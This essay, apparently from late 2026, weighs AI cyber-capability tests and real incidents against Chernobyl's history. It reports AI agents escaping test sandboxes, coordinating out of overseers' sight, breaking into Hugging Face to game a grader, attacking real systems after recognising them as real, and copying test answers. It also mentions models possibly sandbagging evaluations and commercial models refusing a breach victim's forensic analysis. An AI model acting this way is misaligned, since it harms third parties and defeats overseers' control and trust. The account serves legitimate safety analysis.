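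Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection, but no security team was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold.

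The two earlier ranges also began with the attacker already inside the network, so all three tested how well a model can spread once inside. AISI plans to test breaking in separately in the next version of Zero Energy. The lack of evidence from these tests about breaking in is not very reassuring, because criminals often get in with just a stolen password.

Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no internet access and no human to steer them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways to break in but also less to search through.

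AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the highest in the company's safety framework. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. Whether an unmonitored network counts as hardened is debatable, but OpenAI had little to gain from being too strict, because a higher rating obliges it to add safeguards that annoy paying customers.

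Tests on a simulated network also don't measure whether a model can find flaws in the products that people use. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", which is the clearest sign in these results that such models still had limits.

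When Anthropic first called Mythos too dangerous to release, some people suspected it was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests. This was a reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but not much reason to doubt that it was dangerous, since both models might have been. The December results make the danger harder to doubt because they come from a government institute that doesn't sell AI models.

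### Chinese evaluations

Chinese organisations also test for these dangers. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, based on a framework it had written with Concordia AI. The laboratory tested recent models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. For each, it set a red line for intolerable danger and a yellow line for early warning.

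No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The hacking result is now mainly of historical interest, because it came nine months before a model first finished The Last Ones. The laboratory added more complex hacking scenarios in an updated report in February 2026.

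Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring project that compares dozens of models from Chinese and Western companies. It scores how capable each model is in a dangerous subject and how reliably it refuses harmful requests, then combines the two scores into a risk index. This reflects the danger of a model as released to the public better than a test with safeguards off. For an open-weight model, though, the refusal score may overstate its safety, because retraining can remove the refusals.

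The World AI Conference in Shanghai held a forum on frontier AI and agents on 19 July 2026. Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that more than twenty experts and policymakers attended and that the organisers released five pieces of work. These included technical tools, a grading standard, emergency plans and an overview of the industry. One of the forum's three themes was what to do if agents escape control.

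The Sina report contains no test scores, so the forum adds evidence about concern in China but not about what models can do. People are less likely to do the work of writing an emergency plan for runaway agents if they think only Americans need to worry about them.

### Open-weight models

OpenAI could apply its own safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, AISI tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted fewer restrictions. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options.

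A company can watch for misuse, ban customers or add filters only while the model runs on computers the company controls. After publishing the weights, it can release a safer version, but the old one will still work, and criminals have no reason to switch. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model irreversible.

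Some safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse harmful requests, remain when its weights are downloaded, but Casper found that very little retraining can remove them. AISI had hardly any trouble with safeguards when it tested the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did not prevent the evaluation.

Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because prompting cannot make a model recall something it never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Casper was one of the paper's lead writers, and the contributors included employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

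Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

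Filtering probably had only a small effect because a model that understands software well enough to repair it also understands a good deal about how to break it, even if the developer leaves articles about attacks out of the training data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where more of the danger lies in specialised facts that ordinary users never need. Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score on a popular kind of test when few customers would have objected to a higher one.

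In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by more on its cyber ranges than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and usually stalled after about a third of the steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. If the problem was losing track, general progress on agents would solve it. The open-weight models cost less to run, at about $46 for a full-length run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

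If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between March and June 2027, around when the London signers' forecast falls due. AISI warns that the earlier lag does not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps. Developers might also filter their data or decide not to publish their models. But the estimate indicates roughly how long defenders have to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

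Engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba defended open models at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November, though they accepted that openness adds to the risk. Gao Xi of DeepSeek argued that every model carries security risks, whether a company publishes it or sells access, and that malice can come from people or from AI itself. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba said that restricting openness could not solve the root problem, and that laws and technical standards would have to help, Guangming Online reports. He also thought that open models speed up the spread of AI, and that well-governed releases would help the field reach AGI faster and more safely.

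There is a good case for open-weight models, which AISI also emphasizes. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone else. A business can rely on one without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw it, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. Researchers can study the model's internals, and some of AISI's own safety work depends on this access. For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the risks.

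Gao's argument is weaker for the few models that are very good at hacking, because a company can still repair or withdraw a closed one. Liu is right that restrictions alone will not solve the problem, because other developers will eventually build models that are as good at hacking. A six-month delay would still be useful if defenders spent it repairing software. Liu's remedies are also more compatible with restrictions than he implied, since a law on dangerous models would probably have to cover when a company may publish one.

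### A trial in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested people as well as models. The London signers noted that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some laboratory tasks, but this does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on a series of tasks in a real laboratory. They were randomly divided into two groups, one with access to the internet and mid-2025 AI models, and the other with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference well within the range of chance. In one individual task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but that difference could also have been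 due to chance.

The trial's result was fairly reassuring about the models of 2025. A beginner who asks a chatbot for help still has to handle the equipment, notice when something looks wrong and repeat failed steps. Good written advice evidently did not make up for lack of practice. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since.

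The gap between test scores and real ability is probably smaller in hacking than in the laboratory, where a person had to turn the model's advice into action. In a cyber range, the model itself runs the same kinds of commands it would use on a real network.

### From a simulated network to a disaster

In all of AISI's ranges, people told the model to attack, so the results are about misuse and show very little about whether a model would attack on its own initiative. They are indirectly relevant to loss of control, because an agent that turned against its operators would be harder to contain if it could break into other machines.

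Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes prove that it could do the task, but GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can tell when they are being tested and may understate their abilities.

Taking control of a network also doesn't necessarily hurt people. In Zero Energy, the models only had to gain control of the research company's systems. To cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, an attacker would have to choose a target that many lives depend on, avoid detection long enough to do damage, and prevent a quick recovery. A hospital with good backups and staff who can work on paper might get through an attack that would be deadly elsewhere. AISI's ranges contain no patients, backups or engineers who can operate a valve by hand, so the results cannot show whether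 an attack would cause a week of costly disruption or a catastrophe.

The tests also leave out most of what defenders can do with the same models. Bengio and colleagues report that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If a defender finds a flaw first, an attacker may never get to use it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, and attacks had not yet risen comparably.

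This changed within two months. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers were using cheap open models rather than anything like GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests of the best models are therefore a poor guide to the attacks happening at the same time, but may be a reasonable guide to what attackers will be able to do some months later.

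## What has already gone wrong

AI agents have already attacked real organisations, sometimes on criminals' instructions and sometimes without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host a website where developers share models. That autumn, the British and American authorities warned of a wave of attacks by people using AI. Both loss of control and misuse have therefore happened outside simulations, though on a small scale. No incident known by early December amounted to a Chernobyl moment, and there were no known deaths.

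### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. As in AISI's tests, the models ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and out of contact with the other agents. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. These were the main events, mostly according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

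- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal system, which later becomes their message board.
- **Late May:** Agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices this and some of the messages, but the people who later handle the problem don't realise how much the agents are communicating.
- **4–8 July:** Heavy use by the agents knocks out the shared system. OpenAI rebuilds it, which deletes the messages, and restarts the tests. By 8 July the agents have a new message board and are back on the internet.
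- **10–13 July:** Agents find login details for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online, then break into its servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, which have also taken control of one of its research clusters. It then connects them to the attack on Hugging Face.
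- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility.

In Fortune, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the first public explanation, that the models wanted to cheat on the test. This was roughly right but incomplete. OpenAI later asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic marker to reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the marker didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

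About 1,200 agents sent some 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Others declined, and a few tried to stop it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its task did not cover attacking a real company, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO". It treated that message as authorisation, which is a serious weakness if companies are going to use agents in large teams.

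This was loss of control, because no person had asked for the attack or wanted it. It was brief because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. The fix in early July failed within days, but OpenAI didn't yet understand the problem. The company seems to have had more trouble noticing the agents than stopping them.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with public models. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. However, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. The harm probably stayed small mostly because they were looking for a marking scheme. Someone with the same access who wanted to do harm could have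 done much more.

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyze over 17,000 recorded events. The leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal planning one, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. The company's business depends on open models, which gave it a reason to tell this story, but it is still a good example of how open weights can help a defender.

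OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of models meant for release, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It admitted that it should have acted on the early signs. It estimated that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make this behaviour over 100 times less common. That is more reassuring about the products people use than about testing, because companies test their newest models before release, often with safeguards off.

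On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. Thorbecke credits the incident with starting the AI safety debate that followed in September.

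Security specialists were less impressed by the hacking itself. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, argues that the attacker's speed and independence are new but its methods are not, so most of the lessons are old ones about isolating untrusted code and protecting credentials. This seems right, but it's only partly comforting, because organisations have known those lessons for years and many still haven't applied them.

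### The Anthropic cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

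In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified that target as real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what people want. That fairly describes how they began, since a model told to attack a fictional company could understandably mistake a real one with the same name for its target. It describes Opus 4.7's later behaviour less convincingly, because the model recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped because of that. The cause was therefore mostly human error, with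 some loss of control. The known harm was small, and the main consequence was that Anthropic tightened its testing.

### Kimi K3 and the open door

Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported the Chinese case on 7 August. It had been testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking challenges, using free software from AISI. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model checked what it could reach and found that it could access GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model then downloaded the test material and searched it for the solutions.

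Frontier's head, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the model's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model", in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026). AISI replied that its software had no inherent vulnerability and that Frontier's setup had caused the problem. Frontier said that it had found a leak in the sandbox and had not meant to allow internet access.

Singer's conclusion goes too far, because looking up the answers shows that a model will cheat, not that it can hack. A very good hacker would have had less need to look them up. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. "Broke out" is also a strong phrase, since the model used a connection that somebody had left open.

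Kimi K3 attacked nobody and did no known harm. Its behaviour was a mild case of a model doing something its testers didn't want, and nobody was misusing it. The case had no obvious effect on regulation but got some attention in China, where Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper 每日经济新闻 for *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article whose title gives loss of control and a faulty test as possible causes. A faulty test is the better explanation, and it revealed a habit that American models share. That habit could matter more in an open-weight model, which Moonshot can't recall.

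### The wave of attacks in autumn 2026

People had used AI agents for hacking before. In a 2025 case described by Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude into helping it attack about 30 organisations, and broke into "a handful" of them. Claude did most of the work, but under human supervision and with tools the group had built around it.

By the autumn of 2026, many attackers were using ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out most stages of a break-in. Such programs are meant to help organisations test their own defences. The FBI's November notice, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dates the criminal use of ARTEX to August or earlier. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. After attacking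 a cloud backup service, intruders tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers, though the FBI did not say how many attempts worked.

ARTEX's developer took it down in October, but copies and a paid version were still available. As with open-weight models, nobody could recall the copies. In early November, researchers could see over 1,600 installations on the open internet.

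On 3 November, Britain's NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Yet three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Reports from victims probably took weeks to reach the agency, though the situation may instead have changed very quickly.

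Martin reports that the NCSC also said these tools give attackers no ability they couldn't have got elsewhere. The FBI emphasised that people with very little expertise could now attack many targets at once. Both can be true, because a tool can make old methods available to far more people. The London signers forecast that such people would soon have some state-level abilities, and this has partly come true. Unskilled attackers can do more than before, but so far they mostly exploit old and familiar weaknesses.

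The FBI issued another warning on 5 December about attacks on critical infrastructure, government and the police. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The warning refers to "SI-enabled" attacks because the Trump administration has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Readers who don't know this could easily think the warning describes something far stranger than criminals using a hacking program.

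All these attacks resulted from misuse. The known harm was mostly stolen data and cleanup costs, which is serious for the victims but ordinary for cybercrime. Officials responded mainly with warnings and advice. For example, the FBI recommended automatic containment of intrusions and human approval of payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Worse may follow, since the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

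### Why none of this was a Chernobyl moment

A Chernobyl moment requires both great harm and a lasting loss of public trust. None of these incidents did nearly enough harm to qualify. Even the theft of 67,000 people's information was much smaller than many thefts hackers carried out before they had AI.

Trust is harder to judge. Fear of AI became much more prominent in September, when researchers at Anthropic warned that it could destroy humanity, and it is difficult to separate the effect of their warnings from that of the July attack. The warnings were mainly about future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published at the height of the alarm, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which experts judged that existing systems could not make humanity lose control. That report came out in February, before the Hugging Face incident, but the incident doesn't contradict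 it, because losing track of 700 agents for a week is much less serious than being unable to stop them at all.

OpenAI also later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is much better at hacking than the models behind the July attack. If AI had already had its Chernobyl moment, the release would presumably have met more resistance.

The Hugging Face case offers some support for Casper's hope that people can learn without a disaster. It did little harm, yet it led to a bill in Congress, a pause in training and a review at a rival company. But these responses fell well short of binding rules, and the pause was OpenAI's own decision, which it could reverse.

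### Under-reporting and self-reporting

There have almost certainly been more incidents than anyone has reported. Anthropic's models broke into systems as early as April, but Anthropic didn't know until it went looking in July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Meta has reported a similar case, but companies that haven't searched their records may have had escapes they don't know about. An American tester, not Moonshot, made the Kimi K3 case public, so the shortage of known Chinese incidents may be due more to limited disclosure than to how Chinese models behave.

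Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they rely on public reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in the UK, apparently because an American company had used British software. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the July attack as a case of actual harm. Counting entries would give an attack by hundreds of agents the same weight as a model looking up answers.

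Most of what is known about the escapes from American tests comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July, although the trouble had started in May, and did not publish the agents' instructions, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from their task. The investigators did receive about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, which is far more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI's admission that staff had seen warning signs in May is believable because it makes the company look worse. Its statement that other companies' models would soon be as capable is probably true, but it deserves more caution because it makes OpenAI's failure look like a problem that all AI companies share.

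### From small incidents to a large one

Small accidents predict a large one only if they have similar causes. A hundred database thefts are little help in estimating the chance of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, which would need a different target and probably a different motive. The Hugging Face incident is more informative, though one case is not enough to estimate a probability. The agents got around their confinement, cooperated without permission and went unnoticed for days, and these failures could also contribute to something much worse.

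Near misses can also make a disaster less likely if people respond to them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. The same incident could instead make people complacent because it caused little damage.

The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence too. AI agents that can take over a simulated company network by themselves have existed publicly only since April 2026. Even if such agents caused disasters at random at the very high average rate of one a year, the chance of getting through the first eight months without one would be e^(−8/12), or about 51%. The evidence is weaker still because agents were less capable and less common at the start of that period than at the end.

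## What Chernobyl did to nuclear power, and whether AI is alike

Construction of new reactors had been falling for almost a decade when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, and many Americans had already turned against nuclear power after a much smaller accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Chernobyl slowed construction further in many countries, but it also led to safer reactors and new treaties. So it is only partly true that the accident turned the world against nuclear power, though people who warn about an AI Chernobyl usually assume it did. They also have different parts of this history in mind when they apply the word to AI.

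### What failed at Chernobyl

The explosion happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether, in a power cut, the still-spinning turbine could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over, which could take up to 50 seconds. According to Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, the operators ran the reactor at half power for most of 25 April because the electricity utility in Kyiv needed power. As a result, xenon built up in the reactor, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. When the operators reduced the power further for the test, it fell to about 1% of normal. They should have stopped there, but instead they pulled out nearly all the control rods, which hold the reaction back. This left far fewer in the core than the rules allowed without the chief engineer's permission.

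The reactor's design made this mistake disastrous. In most reactors, the water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons. The reaction needs slow neutrons, so it dies away if the water boils off. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water absorbed some of them, so boiling sped up the reaction, which boiled more water. The operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the control rods moved slowly and had graphite ends that at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power rose to an estimated hundred times the planned level, and two explosions blew the reactor open. It had no proper containment building, because one tall enough to enclose it would have doubled the cost.

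Secrecy contributed to the disaster both before and after the explosion. Soviet engineers had known about the problem with the rods since 1983 but had not fixed it. Operators elsewhere never heard about an allegedly similar accident near Leningrad in 1975. According to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), the government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. Soviet news acknowledged the accident on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation.

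Like the Chernobyl accident, the attack on Hugging Face began with a test and some neglected warning signs.

### Why the death estimates differ

Csereklyei counts two people killed by the explosion and 56 by very high doses of radiation, and cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 2,200 eventual deaths among the 200,000 people who cleaned up. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of hundreds to tens of thousands of premature deaths.

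These estimates cover different groups of people, and some are of cases while others are of deaths. The accident may have caused up to 4,000 thyroid cancers, for example, but only 1 to 2% of such cancers were fatal. The largest numbers come from multiplying a tiny risk by an enormous population. If the fallout gave cancer to one person in 20,000, a population of 500 million would have 25,000 extra cases, and nobody could tell them apart from the many millions of cancers that would have happened anyway. Forecasters also usually assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, but it is uncertain whether very small doses do any harm.

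The disruption is easier to measure. About 115,000 people had to leave their homes in the first weeks and another 200,000 in later years. Makarin and colleagues report that Chernobyl-related costs took up 22% of Belarus's national budget in 1991.

An AI disaster could therefore match Chernobyl with fewer than a hundred immediate deaths, if it also drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes or did comparable damage. The London declaration mentions "millions of lives at stake", which would be far worse than Chernobyl.

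### How much Chernobyl slowed construction

In the 15 years before the accident, about 20 new reactors a year started producing electricity. Five years after it, the figure was four a year, according to Scientific American. This looks like overwhelming evidence, but a reactor that opened in 1990 was usually the result of a decision made many years earlier. Csereklyei avoids this problem by studying when construction started. The study covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and fits this equation:

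log Sᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ log Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂ log Eᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₃Lᵢₜ + β₄Tᵢₜ + β₅Cᵢₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Sᵢₜ is the reactor capacity that country *i* started building in year *t*, plus one megawatt so that years with no construction have a logarithm. E is the country's energy consumption, μᵢ allows for lasting differences between countries, and ε is the unexplained remainder. L, T and C represent the accidents at Lucens in Switzerland (1969), Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and each equals one while that accident's effect lasts and zero otherwise.

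Three Mile Island had no detectable worldwide effect, with a coefficient of −0.02. Chernobyl's coefficient was −0.82, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means that new capacity each year fell by 1 − e^(−0.82), or about 56%, and would have been more than twice as high without the accident. Csereklyei instead interprets the coefficient as 82% more new capacity each year if Chernobyl had not happened. When Csereklyei allows for a steady downward trend, the coefficient shrinks to −0.54, a fall of about 42%. These percentages are approximate, because at least half of the observations are years in which a country started no reactors.

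A bigger weakness is how Csereklyei decided how long each accident's effect lasted. She ran 30,504 versions of the equation for every country and kept the one that fitted best. Testing an effect on the same data used to choose its length makes the effect look more certain than it is. Some results are absurd, such as a negative effect of the small Lucens accident on China that lasted until 2004. In France, the results suggest that Chernobyl ended the building programme, although the country already got about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and had little room for more. Still, the same method found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, so it doesn't find one for every accident. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014), has the same main conclusions.

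Makarin and colleagues compared 34 countries and found that each added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl, depending on the calculation. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies and at most 0.3 elsewhere. But they counted reactors in operation, so their figures have the same timing problem as Scientific American's. Construction starts fell sharply around the world from 1977. If a plant took ten years to build, fewer would have opened from about 1987 even without the accident. An earlier abstract of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, mentions longer construction delays in democracies, which could explain part of an immediate drop but probably not most of it.

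The earlier decline had economic causes. The 1973 oil crisis brought high inflation and high interest rates, which badly hurt nuclear power because plants are expensive to build and earn nothing until they are finished. Demand for electricity also grew much more slowly than planners expected. In 1974, the US government forecast that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 would have been enough. According to an analysis from IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, nearly every large or rich country with fast-growing demand had adopted nuclear power by the end of the 1980s, except a few with abundant fossil fuels. That left hardly any such markets to enter by the 1990s.

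In the United States, the damage to nuclear power came from the Three Mile Island accident. Half of a reactor core melted, but people within 16 kilometres received an average dose of only about 0.08 millisieverts, a small fraction of what Europeans get from natural sources in a year. No study has found any effect on health. Even so, utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders, and no new construction began for about 30 years. Chernobyl had no measurable further effect on American construction because so little of it was left to stop.

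Chernobyl probably reduced reactor construction considerably in much of Europe and some other places, adding to a decline that had other causes. Csereklyei estimates that the effect had ended by 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea. Ukraine still got more than half its electricity from nuclear power decades after the accident, according to the Kennan Institute.

### Public opinion and the people who used it

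There were few regular polls on nuclear power in 1986. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power* reports the share of Americans who told CBS News that they favoured building new plants:

| Year | Recent accident | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | none | 69% |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986 | Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | none | 57% |
| 2011 | Fukushima | 43% |

American support for nuclear power fell 23 points after Three Mile Island, which harmed nobody, and another 12 after Chernobyl, the worst accident in the industry's history. Americans were closer to Three Mile Island and had less trust left to lose by 1986, so the smaller second drop doesn't mean that Chernobyl frightened people less. In Finland, which received some of Chernobyl's fallout, positive opinions of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%. American support had largely recovered by 2008, which suggests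 that "a long time" in the definition of a Chernobyl moment could mean about twenty years.

Public opinion alone didn't determine policy. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and closed all four of its nuclear plants, but the Swedish government did not speed up its planned phase-out after Chernobyl despite intense public pressure. Makarin and colleagues argue that companies and unions with an interest in fossil fuels used the fear to their advantage. American fossil-fuel companies' political donations rose by about 40% after the accident compared with those of other companies, though this result is only weakly significant. Politicians who received such donations also became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but did not talk more about hospitals or clean air, so general concern for public health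 is unlikely to explain the change.

The loss of nuclear power also killed people, because the coal that power stations burned instead polluted the air. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn against taking this number literally, and it does seem too high. It would mean more than 30 million deaths if each person who died early lost ten years, and it includes the effects of a slowdown that had begun before Chernobyl. But even a hundredth of those deaths would be far more than most estimates of deaths from the radiation. People who fear a collapse of trust in AI may therefore be thinking of more than companies' profits, since abandoning AI could also lead to deaths if it turns out to be as useful in medicine as its supporters hope.

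### What became safer

Engineers added neutron absorbers to the other Chernobyl-type reactors, enriched their fuel further to compensate, sped up the shutdown systems and set a minimum power for continuous operation. Eleven of these reactors were still running in the early 2010s. The changes had made them less dangerous, but their safety still depended heavily on staff making the right decisions in time.

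Governments also agreed two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 1986, within five months of the accident. The first requires a country to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the second commits countries to help each other in a radiation emergency. Both dealt with failures of that spring, when Sweden had to discover the accident for itself. The conventions came during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can agree quickly after a fright. The Venice statement of 2024 asked governments to report serious AI incidents, without waiting for a disaster to show the need.

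Neither convention required anyone to build safer reactors. The agency strengthened its safety standards, but much of the stricter regulation was national. Scientific American blames the enormous cost of Western reactors partly on tougher safety standards and partly on a shortage of workers qualified to build them, since so few plants were under construction. Stricter regulation thus contributed to the industry's decline, and the decline made new reactors even more expensive.

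### How the comparison reached AI

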